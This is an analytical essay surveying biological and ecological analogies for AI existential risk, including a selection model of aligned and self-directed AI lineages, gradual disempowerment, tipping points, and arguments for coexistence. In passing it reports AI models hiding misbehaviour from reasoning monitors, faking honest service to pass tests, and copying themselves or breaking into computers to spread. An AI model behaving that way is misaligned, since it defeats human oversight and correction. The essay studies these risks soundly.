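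If people remove only 10 per cent of the copies of any system that fails the test, selfish systems still grow fastest. At 30 per cent, honest systems grow fastest. At 90 per cent, systems that fake honest service do, because in this model they always pass, while honest systems sometimes fail by mistake and lose most of their copies. Honest systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

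Better tests would remove the upper limit, provided that serving people remained easier than pretending to. If pretending were easier, no penalty would work. Lo and Zhao cite a similar real case in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning and, under strong pressure, the models learned to hide it. The breeding objection is therefore good as long as tests are hard to fool, which becomes less certain as AI systems become more capable.

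### When dependence rewards good behaviour

Most of Lo and Zhao's paper is about Butler's conjecture. They work on finance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and their central idea resembles insurance. They separate three questions that Butler treated as one: whether behaviour that benefits people emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for humanity to survive.

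The model begins with many running copies of AI systems, called instances. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more copies. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as one company's series of models. The policy is the share of the lineage's instances that are aligned.

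Alignment puts an AI lineage at some disadvantage, so it will spread only if it also gives that lineage an advantage its competitors don't share. Making humanity richer and better able to support AI is not enough, because every lineage benefits equally from that, including those that contribute nothing.

Lo and Zhao argue that shared failures could select for aligned AI systems. Instances of a lineage rely on the same weights, data centres and power supplies, so one fault can bring them all down. People then decide which to restore. If they favour the instances that have helped them, aligned instances survive rather than self-directed ones.

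In a simplified example, a normal cycle has a probability of 0.9, and in it an aligned instance leaves 1.6 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2. A cycle with a shared failure has a probability of 0.1. In that cycle, people restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, so an aligned instance leaves 1 copy and a self-directed one leaves none.

Self-directed instances average 1.8 copies per cycle, against 1.54 for aligned ones. But growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a single cycle with no surviving copies ends a lineage. If each kind of lineage starts with one unit and goes through nine normal cycles and then one failure, the fully self-directed lineage grows to 512 units and then loses them all. The fully aligned lineage grows to about 69 units and loses none. A half-aligned lineage grows to about 198, loses half, and finishes with 99.

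To find the best mixture in the long run, let f be the aligned share. The lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.4f in a normal cycle and by f in a failure, so its average logarithmic growth per cycle is:

G(f) = 0.9 ln(2 − 0.4f) + 0.1 ln f

The slope of this function is 0.1/f − 0.36/(2 − 0.4f). It is zero at f = 0.5, where growth peaks at about 58 per cent per cycle, compared with about 53 per cent for a fully aligned lineage. Selection therefore favours half-aligned lineages, even though no system in the model cares about people or plans ahead.

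### The two thresholds

This result assumes that people never restore the wrong instances. If they instead restore 90 per cent of the aligned instances and 10 per cent of the self-directed ones, the second part of the formula becomes 0.1 ln(0.1 + 0.8f). The best share then falls from 50 to about 39 per cent, because self-directed instances get some of the protection without giving anything up for it. Lo and Zhao call the probability of the right decision, here 0.9, the targeting accuracy.

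The other assumption is that the lineage can't restore itself. If it has backups of its own, it has less need of human goodwill. Lo and Zhao's general formula covers both effects, for the case where people help only after failures:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a shared failure, c is the fraction of resources that alignment costs, and s is the targeting accuracy, which must be above one half. The last quantity, k, is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. A result below 0 means no alignment, and one above 1 means full alignment. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. In the illustration, p is 0.1 and c is 0.2, which gives these results:

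| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration, as a share of human capacity | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 39% |
| 80% | None | 20% |
| 74% or less | None | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 32% |
| 100% | 56% or more | 0% |

Selection favours no alignment if people's accuracy is below a certain threshold, even when AI systems depend on people completely, or if the systems' level of self-restoration is above a second threshold, even when people never make a mistake. The second threshold is 56 per cent here, so AI systems can reach it without matching human capacity. It drops to about 20 per cent if failures occur in only 2 per cent of cycles and the cost is 10 per cent.

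The accuracy threshold may be hard to meet in practice. The owner of a failed commercial system usually decides whether to restore it, and will probably look first at what it earns. In the model, self-directed instances bring in more for further growth. The failures must also be severe, because an instance that nobody restores leaves no copies. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of such events from which to estimate their frequency.

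### How the incentive erodes

Selection can undermine the conditions for alignment even if they hold at first. A lineage might devote resources to backups instead of to people. In the illustration, an aligned instance gives up a fifth of its resources in a normal cycle and gets one surviving copy after a failure. If devoting that fifth to backups produced more than one surviving copy, selection would favour backups and the aligned share would fall straight to zero.

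Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, and a lineage's capacity to restore itself starts at a tenth of the human help available per instance. With perfect targeting, selection favours an aligned share of 41 per cent. If the number of instances grows sixfold, each gets a sixth as much human help. Self-restoration is then worth 60 per cent as much as human help, and the favoured share falls to zero. This would not apply to a software patch that repairs every instance at once. The effect also lasts only if the AI population can keep growing without human help, since otherwise failures would reduce its numbers and make human help valuable again.

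People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone may benefit from the good behaviour it encourages, whether or not they check. In the model, people who check and people who don't are two hereditary types, and if the benefits are fully shared, the type that checks dies out. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but usually only if enough people do it from the start.

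Treating this as human heredity is odd, because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, which in the model spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Free-riding could happen much faster through budgets, because a company that closes its evaluation team saves money immediately and still benefits from the good behaviour that other companies' checks produce.

Alignment imposed through penalties can fade in a similar way after the penalties end. If people then help all systems equally and full alignment shrinks a lineage by 5 per cent per cycle relative to a self-directed one, the aligned lineage's relative size falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within 50 cycles.

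### Whether it is enough for human survival

Selection might consistently favour some alignment, but not enough to keep the human population from shrinking. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. Suppose these effects become much larger than ordinary population growth. If one self-directed instance does as much harm as one aligned instance does good, about half of the instances must be aligned to prevent the population from shrinking. If it does twice as much harm, about two thirds must be aligned, which is more than the illustration gives even with perfect targeting.

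If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking humanity restores fewer of them, the AI population collapses when systems next fail, and people recover. Butler was partly right, because in this model complete dependence on people prevents AI from driving them to extinction, even when it doesn't make AI kind. This limit doesn't apply to an AI population that can restore itself and outgrow humanity.

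In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao gave AI considerable capacity to restore itself and let human repair capacity rise with the human population. Two runs began identically. In the first, five failures occurred during the first human generation, which slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to multiply until their help was valuable enough to sustain sufficient alignment. In the second, there was only one failure, AI grew quickly, and the human population declined towards zero. Alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

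That percentage depends on values that the modellers chose, and nobody has measured the real ones. The same is true of Lo and Zhao's broader test, which drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative and always assumed that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. More favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share raised this to 99.7 per cent, so the figure can't serve as a probability of survival.

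Rewards in normal times also made a large difference. When people raised the normal growth of the systems they favoured by a fifth, still with imperfect targeting, the original 2.4 per cent rose to 36.4 per cent. If well-targeted rewards make up for all the growth lost to alignment, selection favours full alignment, however rare failures are.

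## Collapse through cascades and slow erosion

In the comparisons with gorillas and with natural selection, AI systems gain what people lose. But a complex system can also fail without anyone gaining, as when a bank run ruins the owners along with the depositors. Several writers expect an AI catastrophe to be more like this kind of failure. Some describe many moderate harms that weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a shock brings them down. Others describe a slow loss of human influence with no dramatic event. Ecologists use much of the same vocabulary for similar changes they have observed.

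### How a clear lake turns murky

In a clear, shallow lake, plants grow across much of the bottom. Their roots hold the mud down, and their leaves shelter water fleas that eat algae. Fertiliser from farms feeds the algae, but for years the water may look almost as clear as before. Eventually the algae grow thick enough to shade the plants, which start to die. Wind then stirs up the loose mud, the water gets darker and more plants die.

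This is a feedback, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and, in this case, strengthens it. The fertiliser level at which the feedback takes over is a tipping point. The damage also spreads from species to species in a cascade. Pike hunt from cover among the plants, so losing the plants makes pike scarcer. More bream then survive, and they stir up more mud as they feed.

Undoing the change is harder than causing it. Suppose the lake turned murky when phosphorus reached 100 micrograms per litre. Cutting phosphorus to 90 will not clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear have gone. Phosphorus might have to fall to 40. The murky lake is still full of life, though, so passing a tipping point can change which species live in a place without killing everything there.

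Kemp (2023) writes in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that coral reefs can turn into beds of algae in a similar way. He reports early findings that one such change often sets off others, and that larger and more complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely.

### Many small harms instead of one decisive event

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) applies this thinking to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that a superintelligent machine causes one abrupt disaster. On her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, likewise treat systemic risk as the accumulation of many specific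 harms over time.

Kasirzadeh sets her illustration in 2040 and calls it MISTER, from the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes are so common that rational public debate has become nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots break out. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

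No single AI system in this story could have destroyed civilisation. The cyberattack does so much damage because of what came before it, and a healthier society might have coped. The precautions therefore differ from those against a superintelligent machine. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for the decisive danger. For the accumulative danger, she wants a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings.

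She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it gives little support to the idea of a collapse without recovery. Most economies were growing again within a year or two, helped by vaccines that travelled through the same global connections as the virus.

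Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track or predict. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and simulations. But each step added to a scenario makes it less likely. If the blackouts, the crash, the riots, the failed response and the wars each had a 50 per cent chance given the steps before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 3 per cent. Her hypothesis also covers many other sequences, and nobody has estimated their combined probability.

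### Harms that make each other worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from deliberately modest assumptions. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, that change is slow enough for people to respond to, and that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip machine. He argues that AI could still cause several kinds of harm, which could make one another much worse and together amount to an existential catastrophe.

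Interaction between emergencies matters because a society has limited capacity to respond. Suppose two emergencies each need 60 per cent of a country's hospital beds. The hospitals can cope with both if they come a year apart, but if they come together, they need 120 per cent of the beds and a sixth of the patients go without.

Bales describes several ways AI could reduce that capacity. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and coup attempts, especially if many ambitious people see no way into the elite. Repeated cyberattacks or biological attacks could exhaust governments, much as Covid at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated homes would have less reason to act. Disinformation would make it harder for people to agree on what was wrong.

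He sees three ways this could lead to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain lasting control over the rest. Competing groups might hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human welfare. Or a power-seeking AI might take over a society too divided to resist it. Only some of these outcomes resemble a collapse, since a permanent dictatorship would be stable.

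Bales compares his method to NASA's studies of how a space mission could go wrong. He concentrates on harmful interactions and mostly leaves out the benefits of AI, though he notes that a dramatic accident might reduce other harms by leading to careful regulation. The method is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

### Losing influence without a breakdown

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that can happen without a trigger or a breakdown. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. If AI does the work, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. The argument extends Butler's point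 about mutual need from machines to institutions.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most jobs more cheaply, wages largely disappear and companies earn more by serving other buyers, including AI systems that make purchases. Competition drives the change, as it does in Hendrycks's account. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers another reason to automate.

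In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on shares or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

People have so far written most of the songs, stories and arguments that influence other people. AI could come to produce most of them, and AI companions could recommend them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never notice their loss of influence over culture, because culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge it. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, but people whose tastes have shifted just like different things. The same was true every time tastes shifted in the past, so the argument needs a way to tell a loss of influence from an ordinary change in taste.

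States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even harsh rulers have some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. A government that funded itself by taxing AI profits, and used AI for its officials and police, would have much less reason to do so.

These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that let them automate more. Kulveit and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that people would notice the changes and stop them.

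A stronger objection is that votes evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them. But pensioners have working children who care about them, and their states depend on workers and soldiers. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people in a state that needed no human workers or soldiers.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, connects this account with individual behaviour. If teams of people and AI produce work faster than people working without AI, they may win the business even if their work reflects human values less well. The economy as a whole would then gradually come to reflect those values less well too.

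*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people might remain numerous and prosperous while losing their influence for good. (Whether a thriving system is a good outcome when people no longer direct it is a separate question.)

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups accumulative risk with gradual disempowerment. But MISTER, the accumulative risk scenario, ends with failing power grids, whereas disempowerment requires an AI economy that keeps running. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises both accounts, observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption fits disempowerment better than MISTER, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power and trade. A collapsing society would build less AI, which might slow the damage.

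### Real analogies and borrowed words

Kasirzadeh's account uses the most ecological vocabulary of these but relies least on actual ecosystems. Feedback, thresholds and resilience are general terms from the study of systems, and she doesn't claim that society will tip because lakes do. She likens the build-up of AI harms to greenhouse gases, which accumulate from emissions that each seem minor, but she uses the comparison to explain the idea, not as evidence for it. She also calls the build-up a boiling-frog scenario, after the story that a frog in slowly heated water never notices the danger, though real frogs generally try to get out.

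Bales argues by analogy, but only at particular steps. Past unrest in unequal societies and the strain of Covid are evidence that one harm can weaken the response to another. But humanity survived them all, so they are not evidence for the final step, to existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives, so they hardly need a source case. They use history mainly to point out a disanalogy. Even the worst regimes of the past depended on people, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI removes that dependence, past recoveries are a poor guide to future ones.

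*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, supplies the missing analogy. It compares a future state living on AI profits with countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. It says that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis receive generous benefits but have little say in how the country is run. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better precedent for the milder outcome, where people are comfortable but powerless. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive such an income if they are already strong. However, the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to work.

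### May's limit on complexity

Ecologists in the 1950s generally believed that complexity made ecosystems more stable, as *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* recounts. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed mathematically that the opposite holds for communities assembled at random. A large random community is almost certainly stable if

s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if this quantity is above 1. Here S is the number of species, C is the share of pairs that interact, and s is the typical strength of an interaction.

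May began with species that would each be stable alone, with every population returning to its normal level at a rate of 1 after a small disturbance. He then added random interactions between them. Some speed up recovery and others slow it, and in a large community the strongest push away from normal is about s√(SC). If that is less than 1, every such disturbance eventually fades.

With S = 100 species, C = 0.1 and s = 0.3, s√(SC) is about 0.95, just below the threshold of 1, so the community is barely stable. Its slowest recovery has a rate of 0.05, so it takes about twenty times as long as for a species by itself. If the number of species rises to 200 while C and s stay the same, s√(SC) rises to 1.34 and small disturbances grow.

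According to the website of the Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group, the proof assumes that each interaction is equally likely to help or harm, that its strength is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and that every species limits its own growth to the same degree. The result also applies only to tiny disturbances around an existing balance.

Real ecosystems aren't random. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* analyses 116 food webs from around the world and finds that their stability is unrelated to the number of species, the share of species pairs that interact or the strength of interactions. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* shows mathematically that links between predators and prey stabilise a community, while competition and mutualism destabilise it.

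An ecosystem can also lose stability without losing species. May's condition describes what happens close to equilibrium and doesn't predict where the populations go next. They might rise and fall in cycles, as snowshoe hares and lynx do in Canada, or settle at new levels. If species do disappear, their loss can make the rest stable again. In the example, s√(SC) falls back below 1 once only 111 of the 200 species are left, even if the survivors are a random selection.

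*Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* notes that researchers have since applied the same mathematics to banks and other social networks. But AI systems might have no equilibrium to return to, in which case May's condition would not apply to them.

May's paper also describes simulations of 12 species in which 15 per cent of pairs interacted. Almost no random community was stable, but when the same density of links was arranged in three separate blocks of four species, 35 per cent of communities were stable. Engineers can arrange AI agents in similar blocks by limiting which of them can communicate or share resources.

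### Crops and shared weaknesses

A system can also fail all at once because its parts are alike, even if they hardly interact. In 1970 at least three quarters of American maize shared a trait that saved seed companies the work of removing the plants' tassels. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop that season.

AI systems could have the same weakness if many companies build on the same few models. Suppose ten banks each use a fraud detector with a 1 in 100 chance of missing a new trick. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all the banks use the same model, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of banks that miss the trick is the same either way, so a regulator who tests each bank separately would see no difference.

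Ordinary software already causes cascading failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

The maize comparison passes Bartha's test better than most in this debate. In both cases the cause is a weakness that every copy shares, and it doesn't depend on biology. The comparison supports a mechanism, but not an estimate of how bad the damage would be. Seed companies had other varieties to go back to, and technicians could repair the computers by hand. Companies that replaced their staff with AI might have no such alternative.

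### Why complex societies simplify

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter focuses less on the shock that finishes a society off than on what weakens it beforehand. He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and rules, and that each addition tends to achieve less than the one before. Suppose the first hundred canal inspectors save 1,000 tonnes of grain a year, the next hundred save 200, and a third hundred save 20 but eat 30. Eventually the society has nothing in reserve for an invasion or a bad harvest. Late Roman emperors, for example, raised taxes to pay for a larger army and bureaucracy, and some peasants abandoned their land.

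AI might delay such a collapse by making administration cheaper. It might also encourage governments to add layers of complexity that nobody fully understands or could run without AI.

Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity. People survive it, and some pay lower taxes afterwards. He also thought that no modern country could collapse alone, because its neighbours would absorb or support it, so the next collapse would be global. His account supports Kasirzadeh's claim about how far a failure would spread, but not her claim that recovery would be impossible.

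### Whether collapse ever threatened extinction

No recorded collapse of a state or an ecosystem has come close to ending the human species. The nearest candidate is a possible population crash around 900,000 years ago. Some geneticists infer from modern DNA that our ancestors then fell to about 1,300 breeding individuals, perhaps because of a harsher climate, but others think the method produced a false result.

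On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, the conservation group EcoResilience Initiative argues that extinction through ecological collapse is "essentially a non-issue". It estimates how many species one type of habitat needs for basic services such as fixing nitrogen, then multiplies that by its estimate of 85 to 500 habitat types. The result is roughly 7,500 to 81,500 species, less than 1 per cent of those alive.

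The group also finds that collapses rarely spread. Land laid bare by volcanic eruptions or by the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War tended to recover in 40 to 80 years. A search for the worst cascades found only six documented cases, including kelp forests that sea urchins grazed bare after starfish died off. Neighbouring ecosystems didn't collapse in any of the six.

This is good evidence against a runaway collapse from local damage, but weaker evidence about damage everywhere at once. Plants and animals can return to a volcano's slopes because they survive nearby. The group also cites the Netherlands, which thrives with perhaps 15 per cent of its original biodiversity, but the Dutch import a lot of food and animal feed. The group grants that its species estimate is for the bare survival of a few people, which could still involve billions of deaths.

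Kemp writes that "we do not know" whether ecological collapse could cause human extinction, and he says the same of every other suspected cause. He criticises earlier writers for replacing this question with an easier one, whether the Earth would become uninhabitable. People could die out on a habitable planet if hunger led to war and war to disease. The same criticism could be made of EcoResilience Initiative's count of species.

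His historical cases show how much a society's condition affects whether it withstands stress. Droughts and small changes in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of kingdoms and empires, while many others survived similar stress. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into a rapid and lasting crisis during a similar one, apparently because war and inequality had already weakened it.

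Kemp imagines how extinction might happen. By 2075 the world is 4°C warmer, and governments cool it by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Political tensions lead to a nuclear war, which stops the spraying, and temperatures shoot up. A modified smallpox virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild industry because earlier generations have used up the fossil fuels that were easy to reach, and the last person dies in New Zealand.

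The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp's story depends on a nuclear war and an escaped virus, and EcoResilience Initiative allows that ecological collapse could be the last straw after other disasters. They differ over how much a contributing cause should count. Suppose a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction on a healthy planet and a 1 in 100 chance on a ruined one. The ruin would make the war ten times as likely to cause extinction, even though it could not kill everyone by itself. Kemp's approach is better for deciding what to prevent, but nobody has reliable figures for it.

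As analogies for AI, these source cases support civilisational collapse much better than extinction. A collapse becomes an existential catastrophe only if something prevents recovery. In Kemp's story, that is the lack of easily reached fuel, and in gradual disempowerment it is AI itself, which keeps doing the work that used to give people their influence. The murky lake matches gradual disempowerment more closely than Rome does, because its algae and loose mud stop the plants from coming back.

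### Early-warning signals

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, as May's community did at 0.95. Ecologists look for this in records of, say, the algae in a lake. If recovery is slow, this week's level resembles last week's more closely, and the ups and downs get larger. In a simple model, a fraction a of each week's departure from normal carries over to the next week, and random shocks with variance v are added. The variance of the record is then

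v / (1 − a²)

When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance goes up about fourfold, from 1.3v to 5.3v.

These signals appear reliably in models and sometimes in experiments. In Wisconsin, ecologists gradually added largemouth bass to a small lake to force a change in its food web, and saw warning signs in the algae more than a year before the change was complete. In long records from other lakes and from the sea, however, the signals were often missing before abrupt changes and sometimes appeared when no change followed. Detecting them requires frequent measurements over many years, and they give no warning of a collapse caused by a sudden outside shock.

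Even a fairly good signal would raise many false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 5 lakes out of 100 are about to tip, and the signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. It would correctly flag 4 lakes and wrongly flag 19.

Researchers have reported slower recovery before several upheavals among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, based on the dates when the Pueblo cut timber for building. The researchers already knew when the upheavals had happened, so this was not a prediction. Kasirzadeh leaves open which signals would show that harms from AI were nearing a threshold, though others have proposed applying indicators from ecology to AI. Gradual disempowerment might not have a threshold. If workers' share of income fell by one percentage point a year for forty years, people would learn more from watching that share than from waiting for signs of a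 tipping point.

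## Coexistence and mutual dependence as the more common outcome

Most species live near more powerful ones without dying out. House sparrows nest in city roofs, and trillions of bacteria live in the human gut, where they help digest food. Some writers think these cases are a better guide to AI than gorillas or the moa, and that people who predict extinction have misunderstood biology.

In May 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, who work on AI at Google and at universities in Montreal, replied that year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that such an extinction was possible but very unlikely. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI will one day exist, and they draw much of their case from evolutionary biology.

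### Intelligence and extinction

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They know of no species besides humans that has done so, and point out that less intelligent species have often driven more intelligent ones extinct. Their example is the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, when three quarters of all species disappeared. Scientists believe one cause was the spread of land plants, which changed the atmosphere. On one account, the roots of the first forests broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae multiplied there, and their decay used up the oxygen that fish needed. In recent decades the chytrid fungus, which has no brain, has wiped out dozens of frog species.

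These cases count against the first step of the second species argument, but they are not very reassuring. The plants ruined the sea for the fish without outwitting them or even living in the same place. Their example, like that of Guam's tree snake, suggests that an AI system could do great harm without being superintelligent. Richards and colleagues partly agree, since they think flawed AI is more likely than a superintelligence to cause accidents with nuclear weapons.

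The other biological argument is that species form a web rather than a ladder. Each depends on others and none is at the top, and biologists mostly use "dominance" for relations between individuals of the same species. The biology is right, but members of a web can still have very unequal power. Humans, for example, had wiped out California's grizzly bears by about 1926.

Critics reply that the Devonian is a poor comparison, because for most of the history of life, differences in intelligence were small and mattered less than size, speed or poison. Humans are the first species with a large lead in intelligence, and that lead has been bad for many other animals. But this is only one case, so it can't show how such leads usually affect other species.

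### Three routes to extinction, as of 2023

Richards and colleagues described three ways one species drives another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting or overconsumption, and changing the climate or habitat. They wrote that none of these applied to AI "as it stands".

Richards and colleagues thought mutualism between AI and humans far more likely than competition. They argued that AI was not competing with people for resources, because people supplied it with electricity, raw materials and chips. A superintelligence would presumably see this and try to preserve humanity, which is as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to humans. If machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, cable-laying and building of power stations, however, AI might decide that people were superfluous. Richards and colleagues expected this automation to take a long time, because robotics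 was advancing much more slowly than software, and they thought each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

AI had no physical means of hunting people. It could kill large numbers of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments could refuse to build autonomous ones. Training and running AI produced a tiny share of computing's total emissions, and AI could not expand without people to build the data centres.

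The Devonian example doesn't depend on the state of AI, but the claims about the three routes do. The energy claim is now outdated. Richards and colleagues expected some savings because a developer could train a large model once and then adapt it to many tasks, but developers have kept training new ones. AI systems have also become better at spreading. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. These systems still need computers that people build, power and repair, so the claim now depends mainly on how much physical work AI can take over.

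The comparison with plants is also weaker than it looks, because people need plants in general but still clear forests. AI systems that relied on electricians and chip engineers would have a reason to keep those people alive and well, but that reason wouldn't apply to everyone else.

It is also unclear whether people would use their chances to intervene, because competition rewards companies that automate. Richards and colleagues consider whether AI might manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommend training people to spot this, as companies already do with fraudulent emails. Such training could help against deception, but an AI system with money could simply pay builders to put up a power station.

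They conclude that extinction by AI should not be a global priority, and compare it to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because one is unlikely. Astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has such a record for AI. The biological case for a low probability also holds only while AI needs people.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

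A broader argument for coexistence is that AI may become very powerful and have aims that conflict with ours, but similar conflicts in nature often end short of catastrophe, in mutualism, avoidance or indifference.

In the argument for coexistence, the answer to Bostrom's sparrow fable is a fable about bees. In 10,000 BC, some learned bees worry that humans, whose abilities are growing, might one day destroy them on purpose or by accident. The worry is not foolish, but bees who understood pollination would also see that humans would have a reason to look after them. Jellyfish might have had the same fear, but people find it much easier to swim somewhere else than to try to exterminate them, and people give almost no thought to plankton.

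Mutualism can even arise between a predator and its possible prey. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and generally leave the young monkeys alone, though they could easily catch them. Researchers found that the wolves caught a rodent in about two thirds of their attempts among the monkeys, but in only a quarter of their attempts away from them.

People protect the bees they use much better than other bees. Beekeepers breed honeybees and treat their diseases, while the rusty patched bumblebee, once common in eastern North America, has vanished from almost 90 per cent of its former range. Mutualism also weakens when one side can get what it needs elsewhere. Most plants feed sugar to fungi on their roots in return for phosphorus, but plants in heavily fertilised soil need the fungi less and give them less sugar. AI systems could likewise stop needing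 people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that can repair themselves well enough are no longer rewarded for serving people.

Indifference is the most common of the three and the least safe. The builders who covered the Xerces blue butterfly's dunes were indifferent to it, and such habitat loss has destroyed many species. Human industry can harm even plankton, because its carbon dioxide makes the sea more acidic, and some plankton then have trouble building their shells. Even on this argument, indifference can kill, and the outcome would depend entirely on what the AI wanted. An AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would probably destroy civilisation, while one that wanted to make art or master Go exhaustively might hardly affect us.

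Go is a poor example of a harmless aim. The board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could work through them all. An AI that aimed to do so would always have a use for more computers and more electricity. Whether an aim is harmless depends less on its subject than on whether a limited amount of resources would satisfy it.

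### Whether power makes coexistence cheaper

One objection is that AI may be far more capable than any animal, and so better at killing. Defenders of coexistence reply that greater capability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with others, as well as to attack them. Divers with a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish could probably also use it on just the occasional one that got in their way, and would have no reason to exterminate the rest. On this view, greater capability alone is no reason to expect more catastrophes than in the past.

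Even if avoiding a rival now takes fewer resources than removing it, better technology could reverse that if it reduces the resources needed for removal much faster. Suppose removal takes 100 units and avoidance takes 40. If technology halves both, avoidance still takes less, at 20 units against 50. But if technology cuts the figure for removal by 90 per cent and the figure for avoidance by half, removal takes less, at 10 units against 20.

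Something like this happened with smallpox. For centuries people mostly managed the disease by isolating the sick, because they had no way to get rid of the virus. Once they had a cheap vaccine that could survive hot weather, they eliminated it country by country, and the last natural case was in 1977. Removal also has an advantage that the jellyfish example obscures. It only has to succeed once, whereas avoidance has to continue for as long as the rival exists.

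Another part of the argument is that weak groups can hit back, so strong ones often prefer to share or stay away. Criminal gangs, for example, fight constantly but seldom wipe each other out. This is good evidence about rivals of roughly similar strength but worse evidence about very unequal ones, because the weaker side can do less in return as the gap widens.

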